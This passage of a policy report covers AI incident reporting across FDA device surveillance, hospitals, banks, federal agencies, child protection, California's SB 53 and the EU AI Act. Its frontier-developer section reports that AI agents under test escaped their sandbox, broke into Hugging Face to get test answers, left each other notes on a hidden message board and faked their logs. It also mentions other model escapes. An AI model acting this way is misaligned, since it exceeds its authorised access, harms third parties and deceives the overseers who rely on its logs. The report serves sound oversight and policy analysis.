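*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 events reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Only 16% described harm, while 66% described a hazard that could have led to it. The most common contributor, in 82% of events, was the data going into the algorithm, such as a poor image, rather than how the algorithm processed it. Problems with how people used the device made up 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

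*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports to determine whether the AI had contributed to the event. It might have contributed in 108 of them (25%), while 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The second figure is more troubling because manufacturers and hospitals had completed these reports and the FDA had accepted them.

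*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) describes the widest search, which found 943 reports for roughly 950 devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. Nearly all the reports were about a handful of products, and most devices had none. The database does not show whether the devices without reports were harmless, were little used, or failed in ways that nobody recognised. The products with many reports are not necessarily the dangerous ones, because their makers may report diligently or their errors may be easy to notice.

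Recalls provide a partial check on the empty records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which occurred within a year of authorisation. That is too many recalls to treat the empty records as evidence of safety, at least for newly authorised products.

Babic and colleagues argue that a system built around single events is badly suited to an algorithm whose accuracy declines as patients or equipment change. Suppose a program for reading mammograms finds 90% of cancers, as its manufacturer told the FDA it would. Among 1,000 women with cancer it will miss 100, and none of those misses is a malfunction. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the rate falls to 85%, the program will miss 150. The extra 50 look like the first 100, and doctors may not discover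 any of them for a year or more, so even a conscientious hospital could not tell from any single case that it had something to report.

The form has no dedicated fields for the facts that would reveal such a decline, including the model's version, input and output, the later diagnosis and any recent change in equipment. Reporters can include these facts in the narrative, but they have to know that they matter.

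### Monitoring in the United States and Europe

The FDA has begun to look beyond individual reports. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance encouraging makers of AI-enabled devices to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Neither step changed the reporting duties or the form.

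Other FDA policies make good records more important. A manufacturer can now agree a plan with the agency in advance and then modify its algorithm within that plan without a new application each time. This speeds up improvements, but two hospitals with the same product may run different models. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its guidance on which clinical decision support software it will regulate as a device. Mandatory reporting does not apply to software that is not a device, even when harm follows, or to a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone. Hospitals have to catch those incidents through their own systems.

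The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority, generally within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious public health threat. Manufacturers may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. They must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This trend reporting would better address the mammogram example, but it works only if somebody counts the misses. Where the device rules already cover an AI system, the AI Act requires separate reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

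### What general-purpose AI lacks

NHTSA and the FDA could extend reporting to AI because they could already identify each product and the company responsible for it, and had the power to act on what they learned. These conditions exist only in part for general-purpose AI.

The comparison with AI is weakest on tracking where products are used. Cars have identification numbers, which is how NHTSA could estimate that its Tesla investigation covered 2,410,002 vehicles. Many medical devices have them too. No public register records which banks, schools or hospitals run a given language model, in what version and with what instructions. The developer of a hosted model knows its direct customers, but often not the customers of those customers. When a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody knows where the copies are, so the company cannot send each user a warning like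 a recall letter.

A commercial AI model has a known developer, but deployers adapt the model and hold much of the evidence about incidents. Cars present a similar problem because a manufacturer, a software supplier and a fleet operator may all be involved in one vehicle. NHTSA made each of them responsible for ensuring that an incident is reported, but allowed one report to serve for all. The same approach could work for a model's developer and its larger deployers, but it would not reach an anonymous person running a modified copy at home.

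No US federal agency can recall a general-purpose model the way NHTSA can recall a car. From August 2026, the European Commission can require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine providers that refuse.

Language models also have no clear equivalent of a crash or a device malfunction, and no new agency could change that. Everyone can recognise a crash, and a device malfunctions when it does not do what its manufacturer designed it to do, but a language model has no comparable specification. The same model may draft a legal letter and discuss a rash, and its developer may have promised nothing about either. A reporting rule for such models therefore has to start from the harm or from the limits that somebody set for a particular use.

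## Hospitals, banks, public agencies and child protection

A hospital might use an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. If a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy and a pharmacist spots the omission before the patient takes anything, nobody has to tell the FDA unless it regulates the tool as a device. The hospital can still record the near miss in its existing system for medication errors. Child protection bodies also learn of AI harm through a channel that existed before today's AI. Banks and government agencies keep detailed records of their AI systems, but those records seldom show whom a system has harmed.

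### Hospitals

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals. On 17 September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, released joint guidance for healthcare organisations (CHAI, 2025). The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, has seven elements, including voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events. "Blinded" means that an independent body can share the lesson with other hospitals without revealing where the event happened.

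Under the guidance, hospitals should report harm and near misses involving AI through existing channels. They should enter each one in their internal incident system, like any other patient safety event, and then, where appropriate, send the details without names to an outside body. This applies to administrative software as well as clinical tools, so it covers the note-taking tool and much else that never reaches the FDA.

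One suggested recipient is a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects and analyses reports from many hospitals. A 2005 federal law makes the reports hospitals prepare for these organisations confidential and largely keeps them out of lawsuits, though the patient's lawyers can still get the ordinary medical record. Another possible recipient is the Joint Commission itself, through its process for sentinel events, meaning those that cause death, permanent harm or severe harm. The missed allergy would not qualify as a sentinel event because the pharmacist caught it, but a patient safety organisation could still use the report.

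If an AI tool omits an allergy from one patient's notes at each of five hospitals, each hospital might blame a careless doctor. A patient safety organisation with all five reports could notice that the same tool wrote the notes, provided that each report named the product and its version. Hospitals therefore need to keep the vendor's identity in a report when they remove the patient's. Joint Commission and CHAI only advise hospitals to consider updating the kinds of incidents they track, and their guidance does not prescribe fields for this information. A hospital that does not change its incident form will probably file the missing allergy as a documentation error, and a later search for AI events will not find it.

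The guidance lists a major drop in performance after an update as an example of a reportable event. This would help with the mammography program that gradually misses more cancers, since a hospital that had measured the decline could report it without knowing which women it affected. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking performance regularly, and more often for tools that influence clinical decisions. They also advise hospitals to set up a process for telling vendors about adverse events and continuing errors. NIST's advice on vendor contracts doesn't include such a process.

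The Joint Commission and CHAI defend voluntary reporting by arguing that new regulation could hold back useful innovation. CHAI developed its advice with technology providers as well as hospitals and patient groups, so some contributors have an interest in avoiding regulation. Other industries have found that voluntary schemes work well for near misses, but the number of reports cannot measure how common a problem is.

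The Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership aimed to spread good AI practice to over 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. This target is for the guidance's reach and does not show how many hospitals will file reports. The planned certificate for responsible AI use is also voluntary.

### Banks

For 15 years, American banks managed their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

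Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, an effective inventory holds enough information about each model to understand its risks. Validation tests whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It includes outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. Documentation helps staff track recommendations, exceptions and repairs. All of this would be useful to someone investigating an AI incident, and few organisations outside banking keep records as thorough.

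These records are much better at revealing a model's poor predictions than harm to customers. Suppose a lending model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, and 5% do. Outcomes analysis will expose the error because the bank has every borrower's repayment history. But if the bank also relies on the model to reject 500 people who would have repaid, it has no repayments to compare with the predictions for them. Validators can try to estimate such errors, but the usual comparison leaves out these people and any harm the refusal caused them.

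The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are financial losses, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions. A customer's loss may eventually become the bank's loss through a lawsuit or a refund, but until then it is more likely to appear in a complaint file, which may belong to a different department. Banks could cheaply link complaints to models by adding the model's inventory number to each complaint about a decision it influenced.

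OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so it would not cover the chatbot that invented missed mortgage payments. The OCC, which supervises national banks, addressed these systems separately on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice announcing a framework for its examiners.

OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of failure than to the sophistication of the technology. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the mortgage chatbot deserves attention because of what customers might do after reading its messages.

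Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists incidents and customer remediation, such as refunding a customer who paid twice, among the things a bank's internal reports may include. Remediation records come closer to documenting harm than anything in the model risk guidance, since they should show who lost money and how much. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, and these reports go to the bank's own managers. An examiner may ask to see them, though other banks with the same chatbot would not learn from them.

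The rule for cyber incidents is much stricter. Banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). If a thief had stolen the mortgage records through the chatbot, that deadline might have applied. No equivalent deadline applies if the chatbot only gave customers false information, though consumer law or a contract may require notice.

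Financial firms also have a voluntary framework backed by the Treasury. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the Treasury partnership, which describes the framework as industry-led and "structurally aligned" with NIST's AI RMF, with contributions from more than 100 financial institutions. The framework adds 230 control objectives, which are specific results that a firm's safeguards should achieve. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) describes its four parts: a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of risks and controls, a guidebook and a reference guide.

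According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, many of the controls identify a responsible owner and the evidence an auditor would expect to see. That should make it easier to see who approved a chatbot and what tests it passed. But evidence that a control worked on the day of the audit doesn't show which customers it failed to protect. The framework also needs some updating. KPMG, the accounting firm, lists SR 11-7 among the framework's references, so banks should check those entries against the April 2026 guidance.

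AIUC, a company that insures AI systems, has asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to add a minimum taxonomy of incidents and near misses to its work on AI. The taxonomy would list customer harm as a possible consequence, alongside financial loss, service disruption and harm avoided. Reports would also give the type of failure, how the firm detected it and how long that took, the providers involved, and the control that limited the loss. AIUC would benefit from such data, since insurers need loss records to set prices. The fields are sensible anyway, and the one for harm avoided would let firms record near misses, which model validation has no place for.

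### Public agencies

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which required most agencies to update these inventories at least once a year. It also set extra duties for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system that decides whether to stop someone's disability benefit would normally qualify.

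For high-impact uses, the memorandum required agencies to test the system before launch, assess its likely impact, monitor it for adverse effects, train its operators and provide human oversight. Agencies also had to give people affected by a decision access to a remedy or an appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

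Monitoring and appeals should both produce evidence of harm, but M-25-21 did not create a central channel for reporting incidents. A public inventory can therefore list an agency's use of AI to review benefits and its appeal process without showing how many people appealed and won.

Turri proposes linking government registries of AI systems to incident reports. The registries typically list a system's purpose, inputs, outputs and techniques, and who is responsible for it. An incident report could include the system's registry number, so readers could find these facts without the reporter having to supply them again.

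Suppose the benefits system is number 214 in its agency's inventory. Whenever an appeal succeeds because the system made a mistake, staff record that number, the software version, the date and what the person lost. At the end of the year the agency finds 60 such appeals, 50 of them about decisions made after an update in March, which would be a good reason to examine the update. The agency could publish the totals beside the inventory entry without revealing anything about the claimants, and another agency with the same software could then check its own decisions.

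A number alone would not be enough to link the records, because an inventory updated once a year may not yet list a system launched last month, and one entry may cover several versions. Appeals leave out people who gave up or never knew that software had influenced the decision. Turri also suggests a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials could verify and investigate. Linked inventories would make such a repository more useful, but an agency could start linking its own records without waiting for one.

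### Child protection

The CyberTipline is the main US channel for reports of online child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children accepts these reports from the public and from electronic service providers, such as social networks (*CyberTipline Report*). Federal law requires providers to report apparent abuse images they know of, including realistic images made with AI, but does not require them to search for such images. The reporting form lets providers label a file as generative AI.

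EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cites figures from Childlight, a child safety institute, that put reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023 and over 400,000 in 2025. Several reports can concern the same image or child, and many do not establish what part AI played.

The figures also combine different uses of AI, as Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) points out. Someone may have generated an image, altered a photograph of a real child, or uploaded existing abuse material to a chatbot. A company may also find old material when checking its training data. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported a total of over a million for 2025, much higher than Childlight's, and attributed most of it to Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in its training data. Such reports can concern photographs that AI neither made nor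 changed, and Childlight's total may leave some of them out.

Counting does not explain all of the growth. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Better searching could account for part of that increase too, but reports about old training data cannot have inflated it, because the foundation counted images.

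Abuse images are only one way AI harms children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation made up 447 of the incidents, about a third. Other cases involved compulsive use, self-harm, loss of privacy and wrongful punishment.

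An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so a "report a problem" button inside it would have done little to help them.

Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents mainly to how people or institutions deployed, designed or governed the system, and only 196 mainly to the model's technical behaviour. The coders agreed only moderately on this question, so the proportions are provisional, but they suggest that a useful report has to describe the setting. In the Baltimore case, recording the model's version would help explain the false alarm, but not why armed police responded before anybody had confirmed it.

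The collection cannot show how often AI harms children, because it depends on what journalists, courts, regulators and campaigners made public, mostly in English. It contains no accounts from children themselves. Sudden, shocking events tend to attract more attention than growing dependence on a chatbot, which may never produce a single reportable event. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend compulsory disclosure, with extra fields for the child's age band, the setting, whether the incident involved a depiction of the child, whether the child used the system, and the provider's place in the supply chain.

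They also write that no mandatory channel exists for child-related AI incidents. This is too broad, since providers must already report apparent abuse images to the CyberTipline. The claim is more accurate for the false weapons alarm and for most psychological harm.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not identify users.

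A referral count includes only the cases the operator noticed. The study includes the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, which had no procedure for directing users to crisis help when they mentioned self-harm. That case would have added nothing to the operator's total under California's measure. Better detection will also raise the total, as it does with crash reports. To learn how many users were harmed, the state would need a separate count of deaths and serious injuries, reported by families or doctors as well as companies.

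| Setting | Who is harmed | Who reports | Is it compulsory? | Is AI a field on the form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Patients | Hospitals, to a patient safety organisation or the Joint Commission | No, apart from FDA duties for regulated devices | Only if the hospital or recipient adds it |
| Banks | Customers, though model records focus on risks to the bank | Bank staff, to their own managers | No, under the model risk guidance and the OCC's framework | The inventory identifies the model; customer harm has no standard field |
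| Federal agencies | People affected by an agency's decisions | Agencies, through public inventories | Yes for inventories under M-25-21; it has no central incident report | The whole inventory concerns AI, but it is not an incident form |
| Child abuse material | Children, including those who never used the AI system | Service providers and the public, to the CyberTipline | Yes for providers that know of the material; no for the public | Yes, providers can label files as generative AI |
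| Companion chatbots in California | Users at risk of suicide or self-harm | Operators, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes, from July 2027 | All reports concern AI, but they count referrals, not injuries |

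## What frontier AI developers must report and what they have disclosed

California and the European Union have reporting requirements specific to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. New York and Illinois will add theirs in January 2027. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU, but California officials concluded that their law did not require a report.

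### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which has four clauses:

- Weights: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
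- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

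A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that every clause except the one on deception requires actual harm. A near miss is therefore reportable only if the model deceived its developer.

Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the company must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. A company that takes 70 days to notice an incident therefore still has 15 days to report it. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

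The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain description, and state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The company does not have to give the cause or the remedy, and the reporting section does not require it to tell the victim about the incident. It may amend the report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents.

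Cal OES may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary, which may contain very little, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

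California law lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't meet the federal standard breaks California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version had its own definition of a reportable incident, but the final one adopts California's narrow definition, as does Illinois's SB 315.

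### The EU's duty on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

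The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. A company that loses a week's work to an intruder might reasonably be unsure whether that counts as "serious harm to property".

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days, and the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance.

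| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day row covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. A company that has not signed the code could argue that it must report a breach only if the breach leads to one of the four results the Act lists.

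The Commission has also published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its nine items. The first report covers seven of them: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses, can follow. The company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps its documentation for at least five years.

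That is far more than California requires, and providers may leave gaps if they note what they do not yet know. But near misses appear only as background to a serious incident, so a company that has had only near misses has nothing to file. act legal also points out that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, interim or final, which will make it harder to sort through several versions.

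### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not identify whose agent it was. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off, in an environment meant to have no open internet access. The agents escaped the environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI later deactivated and secured.

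OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its network, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI reported the flaw that let the agents out to the software's supplier and began notifying the owners of other online accounts the agents had used. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

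METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited in, gave the fullest public account in late August. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board where they could leave each other notes, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot establish what the company knew in May or whether it should have stopped the tests. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation.

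### Whether anyone had to report it

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of Cal OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. This is clearly correct for the three clauses that require harm. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the breach meets the deception clause in California's law. The clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the clause. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

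They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no public information in July showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs and hidden messages are strong evidence that they had, but these became public only in late August, after the hearing. If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, its 15 days to report it ended no later than 5 August.

The state's position is strongest on the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to meet, since a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and wrote that it implied the hacking abilities seen in tests also apply in the real world. After publishing that statement, OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the incident revealed no new risk. The office of the assemblymember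 who chairs the state's privacy committee calls the question unclear, which seems fairer than a definite no.

The deception clause also requires a company to judge whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous that makes it, before an investigation can establish either. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports exist to produce this information, so a law should not make it a condition of reporting.

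Herbosch (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable in Europe, but that similar events in future may not be. The simplest basis for a report is the code's five-day rule on serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed the code.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply, and a developer could make the same argument about a similar incident. The code's commitments cover a model's whole life cycle, which supports the opposite reading, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

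| Threshold | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53: weights, catastrophe and loss of control | No, because the harm was too small |
| SB 53: deception | Disputed; state officials concluded that it did not |
| New York and Illinois | Same definition as California, but not yet in force |
| AI Act's definition of a serious incident | Arguable; depends on what counts as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights |
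| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Federal definition of a control incident (October 2026) | Yes, but reporting is voluntary |

### Other disclosures

The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. Anthropic's Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes six more incidents that OpenAI revealed in September. Anthropic gave its account of the visa applications and the false police tip in October.

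US companies made all these disclosures voluntarily. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

Some incidents became public later or by other routes. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Herbosch's article cites two more cases as signs of under-reporting, a May incident at the software package library RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no escapes. They may have had none, or they may have had some and not disclosed them.

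Counting disclosures is therefore a poor way to compare companies. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny, which gives the others a reason to disclose less. Requiring every company to disclose would reduce that disincentive.

### Seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, published a policy brief on these gaps in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that policymakers:

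1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly
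7. require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The Hugging Face breach supports most of these. For the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, the public did not know whose agent it was. The faked logs show why investigators need records that an agent cannot alter. An independent investigator with a wider brief could have asked about May.

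Covering internal tests would not by itself have made the breach reportable in California. Reports under SB 53 already include whether an incident involved internal use, so the law doesn't exclude such incidents as a class. The breach was excluded because it fell below the required level of harm or risk, and the recommendation on near misses directly addresses that threshold.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Its proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach, but not an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else's systems. It also would not include the false police tip, because the model used a public form and took nothing.

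### Objections to wider duties

A wider duty could produce more reports than anyone can read. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors already raise so many alerts that they are burdensome to sort, and a state office with a small staff would have more trouble. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the current scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to capture all cyber incidents at AI companies.

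That is a good reason to leave out an employee's stolen laptop, but a weaker one to leave out an attack that the company's own models carried out. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine routine events in periodic reports and let regulators drop categories that have become well understood. They argue that the law can reasonably cover more events where a report takes only a few lines, as in California.

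Another objection is that early reports will be wrong and will distract the people containing the incident. OpenAI, for example, had to add to its first statement within eight days that its agents had also used four accounts on other services, and that the "pre-release" model was a prototype never intended for release. But the first version was already useful, because Hugging Face and everybody else learned from it who was responsible. A short notice followed by corrections, which both California and the EU allow, solves most of the problem.

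The right length for the first deadline is harder to settle. Arnold and Llerena think reports of many events, including ones like this breach, could wait longer than reports of the most severe emergencies. American road safety officials reached a similar view when they extended their deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. A very short deadline makes most sense where the authority can act within hours, such as by warning other targets.

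The security objection to detailed incident reports is that attackers can use them to find a system's weaknesses, and a government office that stores many of them becomes a target. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from public records requests. A first notice can also omit technical details until the supplier has fixed the flaw, since a regulator rarely needs them on the first day.

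If incident reports are kept secret, other companies with the same weakness may not get the warning they need. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass information to vulnerable companies and to officials with the expertise to use it. The EU can already share reports with foreign governments that sign confidentiality agreements, so the US government might one day learn about an incident in San Francisco from the EU.

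A wider reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If the duty begins only when a company discovers a problem, a company that never checks its old logs never has to report what is in them. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid a duty by investigating less. The same reasoning supports minimum requirements for monitoring.

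### The White House process

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in late September, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It also warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate correction. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the group has no statutory authority. It cannot fine a company, though its leaders run agencies with their own powers.

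The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (users getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

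As Hoefer observes, this is a wider range of events than the control incidents in the federal practices published the next day. Michael's system will need separate categories for jailbreaks and control incidents for the government to learn which problem is growing.

The tone had softened by mid-November, when, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged federal agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The article appears on a software company's website and relies on an unnamed official. At the time, Michael was still working with companies on a standard protocol.

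In early December, companies therefore faced a demand for immediate disclosure with no settled form, definition or deadline. Until the protocol is ready, they can voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA through the channels that the October practices set up. This will at least give them a dated record of when they told the government.

### Bills in California and Congress

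California may act before the federal government does. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. According to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the bill would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have to report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would also place its own evaluators inside the largest developers.

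The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so this change alone would not have made it reportable under the clauses that require harm. But it would make the deception clause much easier to meet, because an event would only have to show an increased risk of a single death.

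Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it. The legislature can take up the amendment in January, when Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024, which Wiener believes would have covered the breach.

In Congress, one bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The AI Kill Switch Act, described by Faegre Drinker (2026), would require companies to be able to shut their models down, which concerns response more than reporting. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) appeared. If passed as written, it could conflict with parts of AB 1, and companies might argue that it also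 displaced the states' reporting duties.

### Open models and ordinary deployers

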